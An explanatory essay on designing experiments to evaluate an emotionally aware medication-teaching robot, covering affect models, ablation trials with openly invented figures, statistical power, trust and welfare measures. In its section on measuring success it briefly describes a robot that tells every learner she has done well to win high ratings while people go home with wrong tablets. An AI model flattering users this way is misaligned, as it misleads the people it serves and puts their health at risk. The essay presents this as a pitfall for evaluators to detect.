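Suppose the pill-sorting robot is deciding whether to repeat a hint. It estimates a success probability of 0.5, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, so the first attempt is worth 2. If each failure moves N 30% of the way to 1, and we ignore the gradual decay that Scheutz includes, N is 0.3 after one failure, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. The value of another attempt falls to 1.55, then 0.70, then −0.16, so the robot stops after the third failure. If each failure moved N only 10% of the way, the robot would give ten unsuccessful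 hints before stopping.

An agent without affect could do something similar by counting. If it started as though it had seen one success and one failure, its estimate of success would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 and then 1/4, and it would stop after two failed hints. A fair test has to include such an agent, because the affective robot might otherwise do better only because the robot it was compared with had no memory. Scheutz calls such affect a stand-in for when better information is not available, and notes that unrelated failures can distort it. If the robot had just bumped into a table, it might give up on the woman too soon.

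Most of the results Scheutz reports come from simulations of simple agents that compete for food. States resembling fear tended to evolve, while states resembling anger did not. Groups did significantly better when agents displayed their fear truthfully and others took it into account. But agents that used a tally of past wins and losses to decide who should get the food outperformed agents with mood-like dispositions. Every honest strategy did worse when agents could misrepresent what they were about to do.

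Dividing the number of correct results by the computation used would need care in a robot that handles medicine. Suppose one version gets 20 tablets right using 4 units of computation, and another gets 23 right using 10. The first has the better ratio, at 5 to 2.3, but no patient would want three more wrong tablets to save electricity. It would be more sensible to set a minimum safety standard and compare computation only among the robots that meet it. The comparison should also include the woman's time and effort, since a robot that asks how she feels every minute uses both.

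### The pill-sorting robot with parts removed

Researchers could build four versions of the robot to find out whether it needs both appraisal and theory of mind. All four would have the same body, voice, norms and ability to see the tablets.

- **Neither.** The robot corrects each mistake at once, in the same neutral words.
- **Appraisal only.** It evaluates events against its own goals and standards. After giving bad advice, its guilt variable makes it go back and correct the advice, but it does not consider what the woman believes.
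- **Theory of mind only.** It estimates what she knows and intends, so it might ask whether her doctor has changed the dose. It does not work out what a mistake means for her goals.
- **Both.** It appraises the mistake from her point of view, and can predict that she will be discouraged before she sighs.

People would practise with one version each, chosen at random. Two weeks after the last session, they would fill a weekly box with 28 compartments on their own. These averages are invented:

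| | Theory of mind off | Theory of mind on | Gain from theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal off | 20.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| Appraisal on | 20.5 | 23.5 | 3.0 |

If the components worked independently, theory of mind would add the same amount in both rows. Here it adds two more correct compartments with appraisal on than with appraisal off. This is evidence that the connection between the components matters, as well as the components themselves. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, the difference of two compartments is 0.4 standard deviations.

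An effect of that size is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.4 between just two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 98 people in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² ≈ 98

Detecting a difference between differences takes twice as many people per group because it involves four averages, each with its own random error. That is about 196 people for each version, or 784 in all. If the effect were 0.2, the total would be more than 3,000.

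Comparing the full robot with the one that has neither component would require far fewer participants. In the example, the two differ by 3.5 compartments, or 0.7 standard deviations, so about 32 people in each group would be enough. This comparison could support the claim that the full robot works, but it could not show whether appraisal, theory of mind or the connection between them was responsible. Testing whether the robot needs that connection would take a far larger trial.

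Researchers could also recruit fewer people by having each person use several versions of the robot. If people's scores with two versions correlated at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.4 would take about 49 people instead of 196. This would work for measuring how comfortable people are with the robot, but not well for measuring learning, because someone who learns to fill the box with the first version cannot unlearn it before using the second.

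Switching off a component may also change things unrelated to it. The robot with appraisal will probably offer more breaks and speak more warmly, and people might do better for those reasons alone. To control for this, researchers could add a robot that copies the breaks and expressions from another person's session. Its learners would get as much sympathy, but at times unrelated to their own state. If they did as well as learners with the appraisal robot, the appraisal model would have contributed little beyond the extra breaks and warmth.

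A language model makes the experiment even harder to design. An engineer building this robot in 2026 might well use one to choose its words, and a model that can solve false-belief tasks can still infer beliefs after a separate theory-of-mind program is removed. Telling the model to ignore the woman's feelings would be a different experimental treatment, and could make the robot unnaturally blunt. Researchers could still test what an added component contributes by comparing the language model alone with the same model plus an appraisal program. If the two did equally well, the model might already be appraising emotions without the program, or neither robot might be appraising them.

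### What should count as success

An experiment can favour different robots depending on what the researchers measure. Acceptance is easy to measure, but it can also be inflated easily. For example, a robot that tells every learner she has done well might get the highest ratings at the end of a session, even if more people went home with the wrong tablets as a result.

People can also reject a robot that would help them. In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, some people read about a computer whose medical decisions turned out well 95% of the time, and others about a doctor with a success rate of 75%. The doctor still got a slightly higher permissibility rating (2.94 versus 2.63), although the difference was just short of significant. People's preference depended heavily on how the researchers put the question, since 72% of another group chose the computer when they saw the two success rates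 side by side.

Trust in a robot is useful only if the robot deserves it. If a robot is right about 70% of tablets, it becomes more dangerous when its manner persuades people to rely on it completely. Researchers should therefore have the robot make some deliberate mistakes, with no real medicine involved, and record whether people notice. A good robot would lead people to accept its correct advice and question the rest. Researchers should also measure moral trust and capacity trust separately, since the robot adviser in Starr and colleagues' study scored well on one and poorly on the other.

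Testing a robot against experts' judgments avoids some of these problems because experts can consider harms that a learner may not foresee. But experts usually judge written cases that already state the relevant facts. A robot could match their verdict on every case and still fail in the kitchen because it mistook a person's concentration for frustration. Experts may also agree that the robot should tell the truth without saying how it should do so.

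The robot is there for the woman's welfare, so that should be the main measure. She needs the right tablets, an accurate idea of how well she can manage, and enough confidence to keep practising. The robot could improve one of these while making another worse. For example, filling the box itself would make her safer at first but more dependent on the robot later. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, describe a better kind of help in work by Demiris with occupational therapists, where a child learns to steer a vehicle that stops itself before it hits anything. The vehicle overrides what the child wants at that moment, but helps the child become a better driver.

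Welfare also takes time to measure. Arnold and Scheutz argue that research should go beyond single laboratory visits, because trust, intimacy and isolation develop over longer periods. A woman who enjoys her first afternoon with the robot may be seeing less of her daughter six months later. Researchers would need to run a trial long enough to detect such a change, and ask participants about it.

Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results. If they test four unrelated measures at the 5% level and the robot has no effect on any of them, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will look significant. They could make correct tablets the main measure and require in advance that the robot tell no lies about the medicine and that the learner be no more distressed than with a human teacher.

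They also have to decide whose answers to collect. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot works for the person it is talking to, for the relatives or medical provider who bought it, or for the wider community. The daughter might be most satisfied with a robot that reports every mistake to her. Her mother might stop using it for that reason, but a survey of the people who paid for the robot would still count it as a success.
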